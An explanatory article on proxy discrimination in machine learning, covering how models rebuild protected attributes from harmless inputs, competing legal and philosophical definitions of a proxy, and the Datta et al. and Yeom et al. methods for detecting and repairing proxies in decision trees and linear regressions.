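# How models combine inputs into unwanted proxies, and how to find those proxies inside neural networks

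## How training can combine harmless inputs into an unwanted feature

In machine learning, a proxy is a quantity that predicts another property well enough to stand in for it. Proxies cause trouble when that property is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as race, sex or marital status that a model is not supposed to base its output on. In a segregated city, for example, a zip code can be a proxy for race. A model can also combine several individually harmless inputs into a proxy, which may predict the attribute better than any one of those inputs. This is a large part of why deleting the race or sex column from a dataset often achieves less than people hope.

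When a model is a short list of rules, anyone can look for a proxy by reading them. But most modern models are neural networks, which consist of thousands to billions of numbers that no person chose, so finding a proxy in one takes experiments.

### Inputs, hidden units and activations

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes inputs (for a loan applicant, perhaps income, address and repayment history) and produces an output, such as an estimated chance of default. During training, a program runs the model on past cases with known outcomes, called labels. It computes a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs were, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats these steps many times.

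A neural network consists of small computing units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, x), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the unit's activation. Stanford University's lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. Inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give a total of 0.87, which max(0, x) would leave unchanged.

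Units between the input and the output are called hidden units because, according to lecture notes from Columbia University, nobody knows ahead of time what they should compute. Learning has to discover it, and what it discovers can include an unwanted feature. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning shows that without the nonlinear step, any number of layers reduces to a single weighted sum, which cannot respond specifically to a combination of inputs.

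### Two coins

Suppose a dataset records two traits, A and B, each 0 or 1, that behave like independent fair coin flips. The protected attribute Z is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. Knowing A alone doesn't help you predict Z, because B is equally likely to match it or not, and the same goes for B. An auditor who checks A and B separately against Z will find zero correlation for each.

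A weighted sum of A and B does no better. For any weights, the scores for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as the scores for (0,1) and (1,0), so the sum can't be high for both mixed pairs and low for both matching pairs.

Two hidden units are enough, though. Kang, in *Deep feedforward networks*, gives the weights:

h1 = max(0, A + B)
h2 = max(0, A + B − 1)
Z = h1 − 2·h2

| A | B | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 |
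|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used this problem in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* to explain what hidden units are for. Adding a feature that detects when both inputs are on, as h2 does here, makes the task solvable.

Neither unit matches Z on its own. Used as a score, h1 has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. AUC is the chance that a random person with Z = 1 scores above a random person with Z = 0. The unit h2 does somewhat better because it is active only when Z is 0, but it is inactive in half of those cases. Only the combination h1 − 2·h2 matches Z every time. Researchers use the term "direction" for a weighted combination of activations that tracks a concept. Someone who inspects a network one unit at a time can miss a feature that lies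 along a direction.

Training favors combining A and B because doing so lowers the model's prediction error. Suppose that in the past data, 40% of people with Z = 1 defaulted on their loans and 10% of people with Z = 0 did, but the model never receives Z. If it cannot combine A and B, the best it can do is predict 25% for everybody, for an average squared error of 0.1875. If it can, it predicts 40% or 10% as appropriate, and the error falls to 0.165 without the calculation needing a column called Z.

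A given training run may not find the best solution, because, as Kang notes, the loss of a neural network is non-convex and training can settle on a worse one. The type of model also matters. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives an example in which the attribute is the product of two inputs. If the data also contain a noisy copy of the attribute as a third input, a model restricted to weighted sums may use the copy because it cannot express the product. A more flexible model could ignore the copy and compute the exact product internally, which would give it a better proxy than the one visible in the data.

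Real combinations are less tidy than the coin example but work the same way. Tschantz points out that the language someone speaks at home is much more strongly associated with being an immigrant once you also know which country the home is in. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law article by Frank Fagan, describes a bank that is not allowed to deny loans because of marital status but has data on changes of last name and numbers of joint bank accounts, both of which are associated with divorce.

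### Many weak cues

Inputs that are each weakly correlated with a trait can together form a composite proxy for it, even without interactions between them. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. A single visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many such cues, which together can predict it well.

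The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose each cue matches the attribute 60% of the time, and the cues err independently of one another. Take a majority vote:

| Cues | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

With 25 cues, 15 are right on average, give or take about 2.4, and 13 are enough for a correct majority. With 101 cues, about 61 are right, give or take 5, and 51 are enough. The average lead over an even split grows in proportion to the number of cues, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number, so adding cues makes the vote more likely to be right.

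A single hidden unit can compute the majority vote. If it has a weight of 1 on each of 25 cues and a bias of −12, its activation is above zero exactly when 13 or more cues point to the attribute. A model with no hidden units can also carry this sort of proxy, since the proxy is only a sum. Deleting suspicious columns weakens the proxy slowly. If an auditor removes 50 of the 101 cues, the remaining 51 still predict the attribute with about 93% accuracy.

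The accuracies in the table depend heavily on the cues being independent. Twenty-five copies of the same cue are still right only 60% of the time, and real cues overlap, so accuracy in real data will usually rise more slowly than in the table. However, training can give the better cues more weight instead of counting every vote equally.

### Why a blind model can still act on the attribute

Computer scientists call withholding the attribute "blindness", and both examples show its weakness. If the remaining inputs determine the attribute, or nearly do, then the attribute is redundant. *Classification* concludes that a model trained without it will reconstruct it from those inputs and compute essentially the same function as a model trained with it.

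Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, connect this to omitted-variable bias in statistics. When a model leaves out a variable that helps predict the outcome, the inputs correlated with that variable pick up its effect. To prevent this, they train the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other inputs don't substitute for it. When the model is in use, they set the attribute to the same value for everyone and shift the scores by whatever constant gives the best accuracy.

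This should help when the model gives the attribute Z its own weight and the other inputs predict Z only loosely. It seems less reliable when they predict Z perfectly. Tschantz describes a case in which ridge regression, a standard method, divides the weight equally between two identical inputs. If a model did that with Z and a copy of Z rebuilt from the other inputs, setting Z to the same value for everyone would remove only half of the effect.

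Blinding can still help. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, a review article, cites research in which masking names and pronouns during training made a text-processing program fairer without hurting its overall performance, and other research in which removing gendered language from clinical notes reduced gender bias in medical classifiers. Presumably the remaining text was a weaker guide to the hidden attribute, or reconstructing it would have improved the models' predictions less. How much blinding helps depends on the data and the task, so its effect has to be measured in each case.

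### What counts as a proxy?

The combination h1 − 2·h2 predicts Z perfectly, but scholars disagree about whether that is enough to make it a proxy for Z. Tschantz broke their definitions down into elements that can hold separately. "Capacity" is how accurately the candidate proxy can recreate the attribute. "Proxy use" means that the candidate helps determine the output. "Bottom line impact" means that the outputs are associated with the attribute. Use is "capacity induced" when the model uses the candidate *because* it predicts the attribute.

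Capacity alone is an easy condition to meet, and whether an input meets it can depend on the population examined. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. An auditor who tried enough subgroups could call almost any input a proxy. Requiring that the model also use the input rules out some of these cases, but it can still count inputs that don't seem like proxies. For example, a genetic test for the sickle hemoglobin allele is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle cell anemia would certainly use it. But calling the test a proxy for race seems odd, because the allele bears on the disease far more directly than race does.

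Prince and Schwarcz (2020), two legal scholars, focus on why a model uses an input, whether or not anyone intended it as a proxy. For example, a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information might have a model that takes in membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts insurance claims only because it is correlated with the genes. One can test for this by adding the genetic information to the model and checking whether membership stops being predictive.

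The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman thinks this account misses a central case. In her example from *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), a bank's algorithm predicts repayment from zip codes, and Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately lose access to loans. Zip code also tracks wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment after controlling for race, and by the test it is therefore not a proxy. That conclusion depends on a strict reading of the test. In the passage Tschantz quotes, Prince and Schwarcz require only that the usefulness derive "at least in part" from the disparate impact, so zip code could still qualify to some degree.

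In a 2025 article, Gabbrielle Johnson, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, used the название *The Hard Proxy Problem* for the question of what makes a feature a proxy for an attribute. This is separate from the practical problem of stopping a model from switching to another correlated input each time somebody bans one. Johnson argues that a feature is a proxy for a protected class when a causal chain that begins with discrimination against that class explains why the feature picks out the people it does. The article's subtitle, "proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional", uses the word first in its ordinary sense of "deliberate" and then in the philosophical sense of "about something". According to a summary of an earlier talk in YFile, York University's news site, Johnson rejects both accounts that depend on what the people involved intended and accounts that reduce proxies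 to correlation. On this view, a feature can be a proxy for a protected class even if it doesn't correlate with that class today.

I think the historical account does capture why a zip code in a segregated city seems different from an accidental correlate.

It fits the Facebook group less well because, as Hellman points out, people with a genetic disease might well seek each other out even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

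The test under American constitutional law is intention instead. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs, when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the law would treat people differently by sex only if the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. Under Fagan's similar rule, the bank may consider name changes and joint accounts as long as it does not intend to deny loans to divorced people. By this standard, machine learning models rarely contain proxies, because few people intend to put them there.

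These accounts disagree about whether h1 − 2·h2 is a proxy in the two-coin lender, even though the network and its numbers are the same under each. For Prince and Schwarcz, it is a clear proxy, because it has no predictive power left once Z is in the model. For Johnson, the answer depends on how A and B came to be related to Z, and if they really are coins, it is not a proxy. Under *Feeney*, it is not a proxy unless somebody wanted it.

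Hellman concludes that each account describes a way people use the word, and that the word's meaning can't settle which account is best. People want to know whether to treat a decision based on the proxy as if it were based on the attribute. The answer depends on whether discrimination is about the decision-maker's reasons or the decision's causes, and on why the law protects some attributes. Hellman thinks the causes matter rather than the decision-maker's reasons, and that race and sex are protected because treating people differently on those grounds is more likely to demean them. Hellman also criticizes Johnson's method, which treats the feeling that a case is morally dubious as a sign that it involves a real proxy. Johnson defends this as a useful heuristic that can fail. But if we use moral intuitions to choose the cases, the resulting theory may be about what is wrong rather than what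 a feature represents.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, goes further and argues that no statistical procedure can cleanly separate race from its "proxies". Courts once used ancestry, religion and birthplace to decide who belonged to which race, so these traits helped to make up the category itself. Hellman replies to views of this kind that the difference between a proxy for a trait and a part of it often won't matter in practice. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, the law should treat the refusal the same way whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or a part of it.

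Tschantz is more skeptical, and suggests that research that tries to define and eliminate proxy discrimination as such may be misusing the concept. That criticism seems right about a single yes-or-no definition, but it doesn't apply to the separate elements, and experiments can measure capacity and use.

### Encoding and use

A network encodes an attribute if someone can recover the attribute from its activations, and uses the attribute if that information changes its output. A network can encode an attribute without using it. For example, we could give the two-coin network a third hidden unit that carries repayment history and set the output weights on h1 and h2 to zero, so that the third unit alone determines the output. We could still recover Z perfectly from the activations, but changing h1 and h2 would not affect any loan decision.

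Recovering an attribute Z from a network is weak evidence that the network acts on it, because the inputs A and B together already determine Z. Failing to recover Z is also weak evidence that the network doesn't act on it, because a method that can only form weighted sums of A and B would miss it.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing only that feature and measuring how much the output changes. The size of that change is the feature's influence, but it needs careful interpretation. Tschantz considers a model that adds two inputs in a population where they always cancel out. Changing one input alone changes the output, even though the output never varies across the actual population. In another of Tschantz's examples, the model receives only a copy of an input. Changing the original while holding the copy fixed has no effect, even though in practice the output follows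 the original exactly. The definition of proxy use that researchers applied to an income-prediction tree requires both association and influence.

So there are two things to find out about any suspected feature. Does it track the attribute, and does the output depend on it?

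## An income-prediction tree that rebuilt marital status

A decision tree predicts an outcome by asking a series of yes/no questions about a person's data. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a composite proxy in a decision tree and defined such proxies in general terms. They imagined a financial company that wants to find customers with high incomes but doesn't want its model to infer who is married. They trained a tree on the UCI Adult dataset, which holds census data on about 48,000 American adults, and left out the column for marital status.

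The tree used a different column, relationship status, as a strong proxy. This wasn't very surprising, because the column was essentially a more detailed version of marital status. The obvious remedy was to delete it too and train again. The predictions of the retrained tree had only a low association with marital status, so an auditor who looked only at predictions might have stopped there. But inside the tree was a new proxy:

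age ≤ 31 and sex = 0 and capital loss ≤ 1882.50

Here 0 is one of the dataset's two codes for sex, and a capital loss is money lost on selling an asset. Datta and colleagues do not discuss how much each condition contributed. Few people report a capital loss that large, so nearly everyone presumably meets the third condition, and age and sex probably contribute the most. Deleting the proxy's inputs would remove three more columns, which could make the income predictions worse. Retraining might also produce another proxy from the remaining columns.

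Deleting columns is still a common response to proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes proxy removal, for example through feature selection, as a popular way to make algorithms fairer. Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reports that companies in regulated fields such as lending typically drop the features they identify as proxies. Sharma works for the online lender Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the methods. The paper's proposed test examines one feature at a time. On the Adult data, it flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. But Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still together reveal a group, so the test could miss a combination like the one in the retrained tree.

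### The definition of proxy use

Datta and colleagues search for such combinations automatically by treating the model as a program and splitting it into two parts. The first, p1, is an intermediate computation that takes a person's data and returns a value. The second, p2, is the rest of the model, with a blank where p1 was. Putting p1's value into the blank gives back the original model. In the retrained tree, p1 could be the check on age, sex and capital loss, and p2 would be everything the tree does with the result. Each such split is called a decomposition.

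For each decomposition, they measure two things. The first is the association between p1's value, X, and the protected attribute, Z. They use normalized mutual information:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin flip has one bit). H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once you know Z, H(Z|X) is the reverse, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The score is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

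The scores are lower than the corresponding accuracies might suggest. Suppose half the population is married, and a yes/no proxy is equally accurate for married and unmarried people:

| How often the proxy is right | Association |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The second measure is influence. Pick a random person, x, and compute the model's output. Then pick another random person, x′, and put that person's value of p1 into the blank, while leaving everything else about x unchanged. The influence is the probability that the output changes:

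influence = Pr[ p2(x, p1(x)) ≠ p2(x, p1(x′)) ]

Suppose p1 is "yes" for half the population and the model outputs p1's value unchanged. The second person's value will differ from the first person's half the time, so the influence is 0.5, the highest possible for a yes/no computation. If p1 is "yes" for only 10% of people, the influence is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, even though p1 alone still determines every output.

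A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use of an attribute if at least one decomposition has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. In the Adult experiment, both thresholds were 0.1.

Because both measures are averages over the population, they can miss a proxy that affects only a few people. Sharma tested mutual information on synthetic data in which 20% of people belonged to a group and 1% of records had a particular value. As Sharma strengthened the link between the value and the group, the share of group members among people with that value rose from 26% to 92%, but the mutual information rose only from 0.001 to 0.014. With the strongest link, the value would score about 0.02 on the normalized scale above, and its influence couldn't exceed 0.02. A model could therefore base its decisions about people with this value entirely on the value and still pass if both thresholds were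 0.1.

### Why prediction has to run both ways

The formula requires X to predict Z and Z to predict X. In the two-coin example, Z is 1 when the coins A and B differ. If X is the pair (A, B), it determines Z exactly, so H(Z|X) is 0. But if Z is 1, the pair could be (0,1) or (1,0), which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The pair contains two bits, so its association with Z is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The bit the network computes from the coins, h1 − 2·h2, scores 1.

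Irrelevant inputs widen the difference. With 18 more unrelated coins, the full set of inputs would still determine Z, but its score would fall to 0.05, while the computed bit would still score 1. If a proxy only had to predict an attribute, the complete input data from a rich dataset would count as a proxy for nearly every attribute. Requiring the attribute to predict the proxy as well identifies the step at which the model has isolated the attribute from everything else.

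Tschantz finds this requirement stricter than the ordinary idea of a proxy. In a gym with sex-segregated locker rooms, someone's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex doesn't reveal which locker they use. With 50 equally popular lockers in each room, the locker number would score only 0.15, while the room would score 1. Datta and colleagues replied that, more precisely, the number can *yield* a proxy when a program uses it to work out the room. That seems reasonable for someone inspecting a program, since the search can then find the room as an intermediate computation. It doesn't solve the problem with the sickle cell test, though, because the room would count as a proxy for sex even in a model that predicts which exit a gym user wants.

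### Masked use

The main reason to look inside a model is that its outputs can hide a proxy. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on the retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for predicting pregnancy from customers' purchases and marketing baby products to them.

Suppose each customer buys one of four equally popular products. Those who buy prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion are pregnant, and those who buy alcohol or camping gear are not. The retailer wants to advertise baby products to pregnant customers without creating a correlation between pregnancy and the ads. So it also sends the ads to customers who are not pregnant and who rarely look at ads:

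| Purchase indicates pregnancy | Customer looks at ads | Retailer sends a baby ad |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

If half the customers in each group look at ads, then half the pregnant customers and half the others receive a baby ad. Receiving the ad is therefore not associated with pregnancy, even though everyone who looks at one is pregnant.

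This meets the definition of proxy use. Let p1 be the check on whether the purchase indicates pregnancy. Its association with pregnancy is 1. Its influence is 0.5, because changing its result always reverses the ad decision, and another customer chosen at random has a different result half the time.

A second retailer sends baby ads to everyone who buys vitamins or camping gear. These ads also have no association with pregnancy, and the retailer has the same purchase data, but nothing in its rule sorts customers by pregnancy. Datta and colleagues call this "no use". An auditor can't tell the two retailers apart from their overall statistics, but can from their programs. The auditor could also expose the first retailer from outside by examining only the customers who look at ads, because the correlation with pregnancy is perfect within that group, but would need to know which group to check.

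### The impossibility theorem

One might still hope to define proxy use by a model's complete input-output behavior, meaning the output it would give for every possible input, without reference to its code. Datta and colleagues proved that no such definition can meet four requirements that each seem reasonable:

1. **Explicit use.** If a model receives the protected attribute as an input, and the attribute influences the output, the model has proxy use.
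2. **Preprocessing.** Suppose a model has proxy use, and its other inputs completely determine one of its inputs. Computing that input inside the model, instead of supplying it from outside, doesn't remove the proxy use.
3. **Dummy.** Adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
4. **Independence.** If the inputs are independent of the protected attribute, the model does not have proxy use.

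The proof uses three fair coins, X, Y and Z, where Z is the protected attribute and Y is 1 exactly when X and Z differ. Any two of the coins are independent, but together they determine the third.

A model that receives Y and Z and outputs 1 when they differ has proxy use of Z, by the explicit use requirement. By the dummy requirement, this remains true if the model also receives X but ignores it. By the preprocessing requirement, it is still true if the model then computes Y from X and Z instead of receiving it.

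The model now combines X with Z to get Y, then combines Y with Z again. The second step undoes the first, so the output is always X. Since Z no longer affects the output, the dummy requirement allows us to drop it, leaving a model that receives X and returns X. The first three requirements imply that this model has proxy use of Z, but the independence requirement implies that it doesn't, because X and Z are independent.

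A program can bring in the protected attribute and then cancel it out, so its use can't be detected from the program's inputs and outputs. Datta and colleagues therefore applied the requirements to the text of the program instead. For example, a program that computes Y from X and Z and then compares Y with Z always gives the same output as one that just returns X, but only the first has proxy use of Z, because Z influences one of its steps. With this change, the definition satisfies all four requirements.

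The drawback of this solution is that the verdict can depend on how somebody wrote the program. The second retailer sends ads to buyers of vitamins or camping gear. If its program looks up the purchase in a single list, there is no proxy. But suppose the program first checks whether the customer bought vitamins and, if not, checks whether they bought camping gear. The first check has an association of about 0.21 with pregnancy and an influence of about 0.31. Under the thresholds from the Adult experiment, the harmless retailer now has proxy use, even though the same customers get the ads.

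### Finding and repairing a proxy

The detection algorithm treats each expression in the program in turn as p1, computes its association and influence, and returns it if both reach their thresholds. Datta and colleagues proved that this search finds every case of proxy use covered by the definition and returns nothing else. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper, adds that the definition doesn't cover every kind of indirect discrimination.

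Computing influence exactly would mean comparing every person in the dataset with every other, which for the Adult data is about 2.3 billion pairs. A random sample is enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 18,000 pairs give an estimate within 0.01 of the true influence at least 95% of the time. A search through many expressions will also turn up some associations by chance. Datta and colleagues addressed this partly by running the search on several different parts of the data and keeping only the proxies that reappeared when they checked the rest of the data.

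To repair a model, a second algorithm replaces part of it with a constant. It tries this on p1, on the expressions inside p1 and, if p1 is a condition, on the branches that follow from it. For each part, it finds the constant that preserves the most accuracy. In a decision tree, the best constant is the most common correct answer among the people who reach that point. Among the replacements that bring the proxy's association or influence below the threshold, the algorithm chooses the one that loses the least accuracy, then searches the model again. Each repair makes the model smaller, so the process eventually ends.

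On the retrained Adult tree, the repair removed everything above the thresholds and left most of the tree unchanged. But a repair doesn't necessarily delete the proxy. In the companion paper, Datta and colleagues withheld gender from another Adult tree, whose first question was about relationship status, which reveals gender when the answer is "husband" or "wife". The repair kept that question and replaced a later one, about education, with a constant. The relationship question then had much less influence on the result, so it passed. This is enough for a company that only needs to limit a proxy's effect, but not for one that needs to remove the proxy altogether.

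To measure how much repair changes a model's predictions, Datta and colleagues took a tree that predicted the grades of Portuguese secondary school students and inserted a second tree, which predicted alcohol use, at random positions. The search found the inserted proxy every time. The share of predictions left unchanged by the repair fell roughly linearly as the proxy's influence rose. Occasionally a repair changed no predictions, because the training software had left unnecessary questions in the tree.

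### Deciding which proxies are acceptable

The algorithm finds proxies but does not determine whether a model should be allowed to use them. Datta and colleagues leave that decision to a human judge, whom they call a "normative judgment oracle". Proxy use counts as a violation only if the judge finds it inappropriate.

In the student data, Datta and colleagues treated alcohol use as the protected attribute. The search returned a condition with two parts, that the student studied little and that the student's father had less education than average. Low study time alone had more influence than the combination and was nearly as closely associated with alcohol use. They thought this use was acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades. They would have been more concerned if the father's education alone had been the proxy, because the model would then have been inferring a student's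 behavior from family history.

They also trained a tree to predict contraceptive use, as an advertiser might, with data from a 1987 survey of Indonesian women. They withheld whether each woman was Muslim. The search returned a condition on education, number of children and age. Again, one part of the condition, low education, was more closely associated with religion than the whole condition was. Here the proxy seemed potentially inappropriate, because an advertiser has no obvious reason to need it.

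These two cases also show that a composite proxy may appear to reconstruct the attribute from several inputs when a single input is responsible, so it is worth checking each part before drawing conclusions about the combination.

The companion paper applies the method to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a legal dispute about promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The promotion rule had one branch for lieutenant candidates and another for captain candidates. The association between race and the outcome was 0.044 for the whole rule, but 0.051 and 0.060 for the two branches. Datta and colleagues argue that this difference reveals the central issue in the case. No minority candidate met the standard for lieutenant. But the data covered only 118 people, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

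### Limits of the method

The number of decompositions to search in a decision tree grows in proportion to the size of the tree. In a linear regression, any subset of the terms could form a proxy, so the number doubles with each additional input and the search can become very slow. Thirty inputs allow more than a billion subsets, so finding the 58-input race proxy in a crime-rate regression required a different method.

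The search can also miss many weak proxies that act together. It examines one expression at a time, although it can treat repeated copies of an expression as one proxy and can pick out non-adjacent terms in a sum. Suppose a tree spreads 25 weak cues for an attribute, like those in the majority vote described earlier, over different branches. Each cue might have too little influence to reach the threshold, and no single expression would contain them all. Datta and colleagues suggest letting a group of separate expressions count as one proxy, but then the search would have even more possibilities to examine.

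The model's owner also has to cooperate by providing the program and accurate data. This is a significant restriction, because the retailer in the masked-use example is trying to hide something. It could replace its two checks with a single table listing which combinations of product and viewing habits receive an ad. The table would send the ads to the same people without a separate step that identifies pregnant customers.

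An auditor also needs to know the protected attribute for the people in the data. Companies often don't collect it, so the auditor may have to infer it. Datta and colleagues defend this by arguing that the auditor's purpose differs from the company's, but the inference can be inaccurate. In an example from Sharma, an estimator gives members of a group a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. A set of applicants that is 95% members therefore appears to be 86% members, which makes a proxy look weaker than it is. Auditors can correct for this if they know the estimator's error rates. But the correction fails when the estimator relies on the feature being tested, as when an auditor tests zip codes using race estimates based on addresses.

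*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) instead defines proxies using background knowledge that someone has written down, such as a rule connecting several attributes. Finding proxies then depends on writing down the relevant knowledge, because under this definition there can be no proxy if the written knowledge doesn't mention the protected attribute.

Even with accurate labels, an unrepresentative dataset can lack an association that exists in the real world, and then the search finds nothing for the human judge to consider.

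Datta and colleagues implemented the method for decision trees, random forests, rule lists and linear models, but not for deep neural networks. In principle, one can write a deep network as a program in the same simple language, with additions, multiplications and conditions. But the program would be far too large to search, and they expected deep networks to require new kinds of abstraction. The results would also be harder to judge than a condition like "age ≤ 31", because a proxy in a deep network might be a weighted sum of thousands of activations.

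## A crime-rate regression in which 58 inputs formed a race proxy

A linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight, called a coefficient, and adding up the results. With 90 inputs, a model has far too many subsets of terms to check each one for a proxy. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a way to search them all in less than a second. Their method uses the same two tests, association and influence, as the earlier work on decision trees, which Datta and Fredrikson also contributed to.

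Their main example uses the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), which combines the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and FBI crime figures for 1995. The dataset covers 1,994 American communities and has 122 possible inputs, such as median rent and the share of homes without a phone. Yeom and colleagues removed the inputs that measured race directly and those with missing values, which left 90. They trained a regression on these to predict each community's violent crime rate, as a naive police department might.

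The protected attribute, Z, was the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents. Association was the squared correlation, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Quantity | Association with race |
|---|---|
| Actual rate of violent crime | 0.48 |
| The model's predictions | 0.65 |
| Best single input | 0.73 |
| A combination of 58 inputs | 0.85 |

The combination left 15% of the variance in Z unexplained, compared with 27% for the best single input. The combination's influence was 0.34, which means its variance was about a third of the predictions' variance. Fewer than 58 inputs might have done nearly as well, because the search finds the most influential combination that reaches a given association and doesn't favor shorter lists.

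Yeom and colleagues describe the rise from 0.48 to 0.65 as the model amplifying a bias in the data, but some of the increase may just reflect how regression works. Predictions vary less than actual crime rates because no model can predict all of the variation. If the model's errors are unrelated to race, the predictions keep all of the covariance with race, so the squared correlation goes up. This effect alone would raise it from 0.48 to 0.65 if the model explained 74% of the variance in crime rates.

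The figures also describe towns rather than people. Town averages usually correlate more strongly than individual traits do, so an association of 0.85 across towns doesn't mean that anyone could guess a resident's race that well.

### Components of a linear model

Write the model as Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, where each β is a coefficient. A component of the model keeps some share of each term:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

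Setting an α to 0 drops the term, and setting it to 1 keeps all of it.

For example, suppose the protected attribute Z and an independent variable N each have a variance of 1, and the inputs are X₁ = Z + N and X₂ = Z − N. Each input has a variance of 2, half of which comes from Z, so each has an association of 0.5 with Z. Their sum is 2Z, which has an association of 1 with Z.

Allowing fractions of terms matters when the coefficients differ. In the model X₁ + 2X₂, which equals 3Z − N, each term alone has an association of 0.5 and the whole model has 0.9. Keeping all of the first term and half of the second gives 2Z, a perfect proxy that a search over whole terms would miss.

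For the decision trees, influence was the chance that swapping in another person's value would change the output. Nearly any swap changes the output of a regression a little, so Yeom and colleagues use the average squared size of the change. When a component takes its value from another data point chosen at random, this average is twice the component's variance. Dividing by the same quantity for the whole model gives:

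influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

They proved that variance is the only measure of influence, up to a constant factor, that meets three conditions: it is never negative, it is zero only for a component that never varies, and the influences of two uncorrelated components add up to the influence of their sum. They couldn't require influences to add up in every case, because a component and its negative each have some influence, but their sum is zero and has none.

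### The geometric search

We can picture each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between their variables. In the example, if Z points north and N points east, then X₁ points northeast and X₂ points northwest. A variable has an association of at least 0.85 with Z when its arrow lies within 23 degrees of the north-south line. In more than two dimensions, these arrows form two cones, one around Z and one around its opposite.

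The components fill a region that contains every arrow you can make by shrinking the model's terms and adding them up. With two terms, the region is a parallelogram. The exact version of the search looks for the longest arrow that lies in both this region and one of the cones. That arrow is a proxy if its influence reaches the chosen threshold. If the search finds no such arrow in either cone, the model has no proxy.

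Finding the longest arrow reliably is hard. Convex optimization works well when any point that no small step can improve is also the best point overall. That isn't true here, because several corners of the region can each be farther from the starting point than everything near them.

Yeom and colleagues therefore added an approximate version, which replaces the length of the combined arrow with the sum of the lengths of its parts. Standard software can find the true maximum of that sum. The sum is never less than the real length, because two sides of a triangle are together at least as long as the third. If the maximum sum is below the influence threshold, the model has no proxy, so the approximate search can't miss one, though it can raise a false alarm.

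For example, in the model X₁ − X₂, the most influential component with an association of at least 0.1 is X₁ − 0.5X₂, which has an influence of 0.625. The approximate search finds the same component but estimates its influence at 1.125. With an influence threshold of 0.8, the search would flag the model even though it has no proxy above the threshold.

A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018), objected that the real datasets had no known answer to check the search against. The reviewer suggested adding an artificial problem in which the researchers would know whether there was a proxy, but the published paper contains no such test. The paper's theorems partly compensate by guaranteeing what the search will find in any linear model, but they can't show that the definition matches what people mean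 by a proxy.

### Inputs that cancel

The model X₁ − X₂ is also a problem for the definition itself. Its output is 2N, which is independent of the protected attribute Z. The definition still finds substantial proxy use, because the component X₁ has an association of 0.5 with Z and an influence of 0.5 on the output (X₁ has a variance of 2, compared with 4 for the output).

Some researchers deliberately build models that cancel in this way. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, considers a proxy P that shifts another input X by β for each unit of P. It proposes a predictor of the form λ(X − βP), which subtracts P's effect on X. If speaking another language at home lowered people's scores on a verbal test by ten points, the predictor would add those ten points back. Kilbertus and colleagues count this predictor as free of proxy discrimination,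 because changing P would no longer change the prediction. But under the definition of Yeom and colleagues, the term that adds the points back is a component and could count as a proxy for ethnicity.

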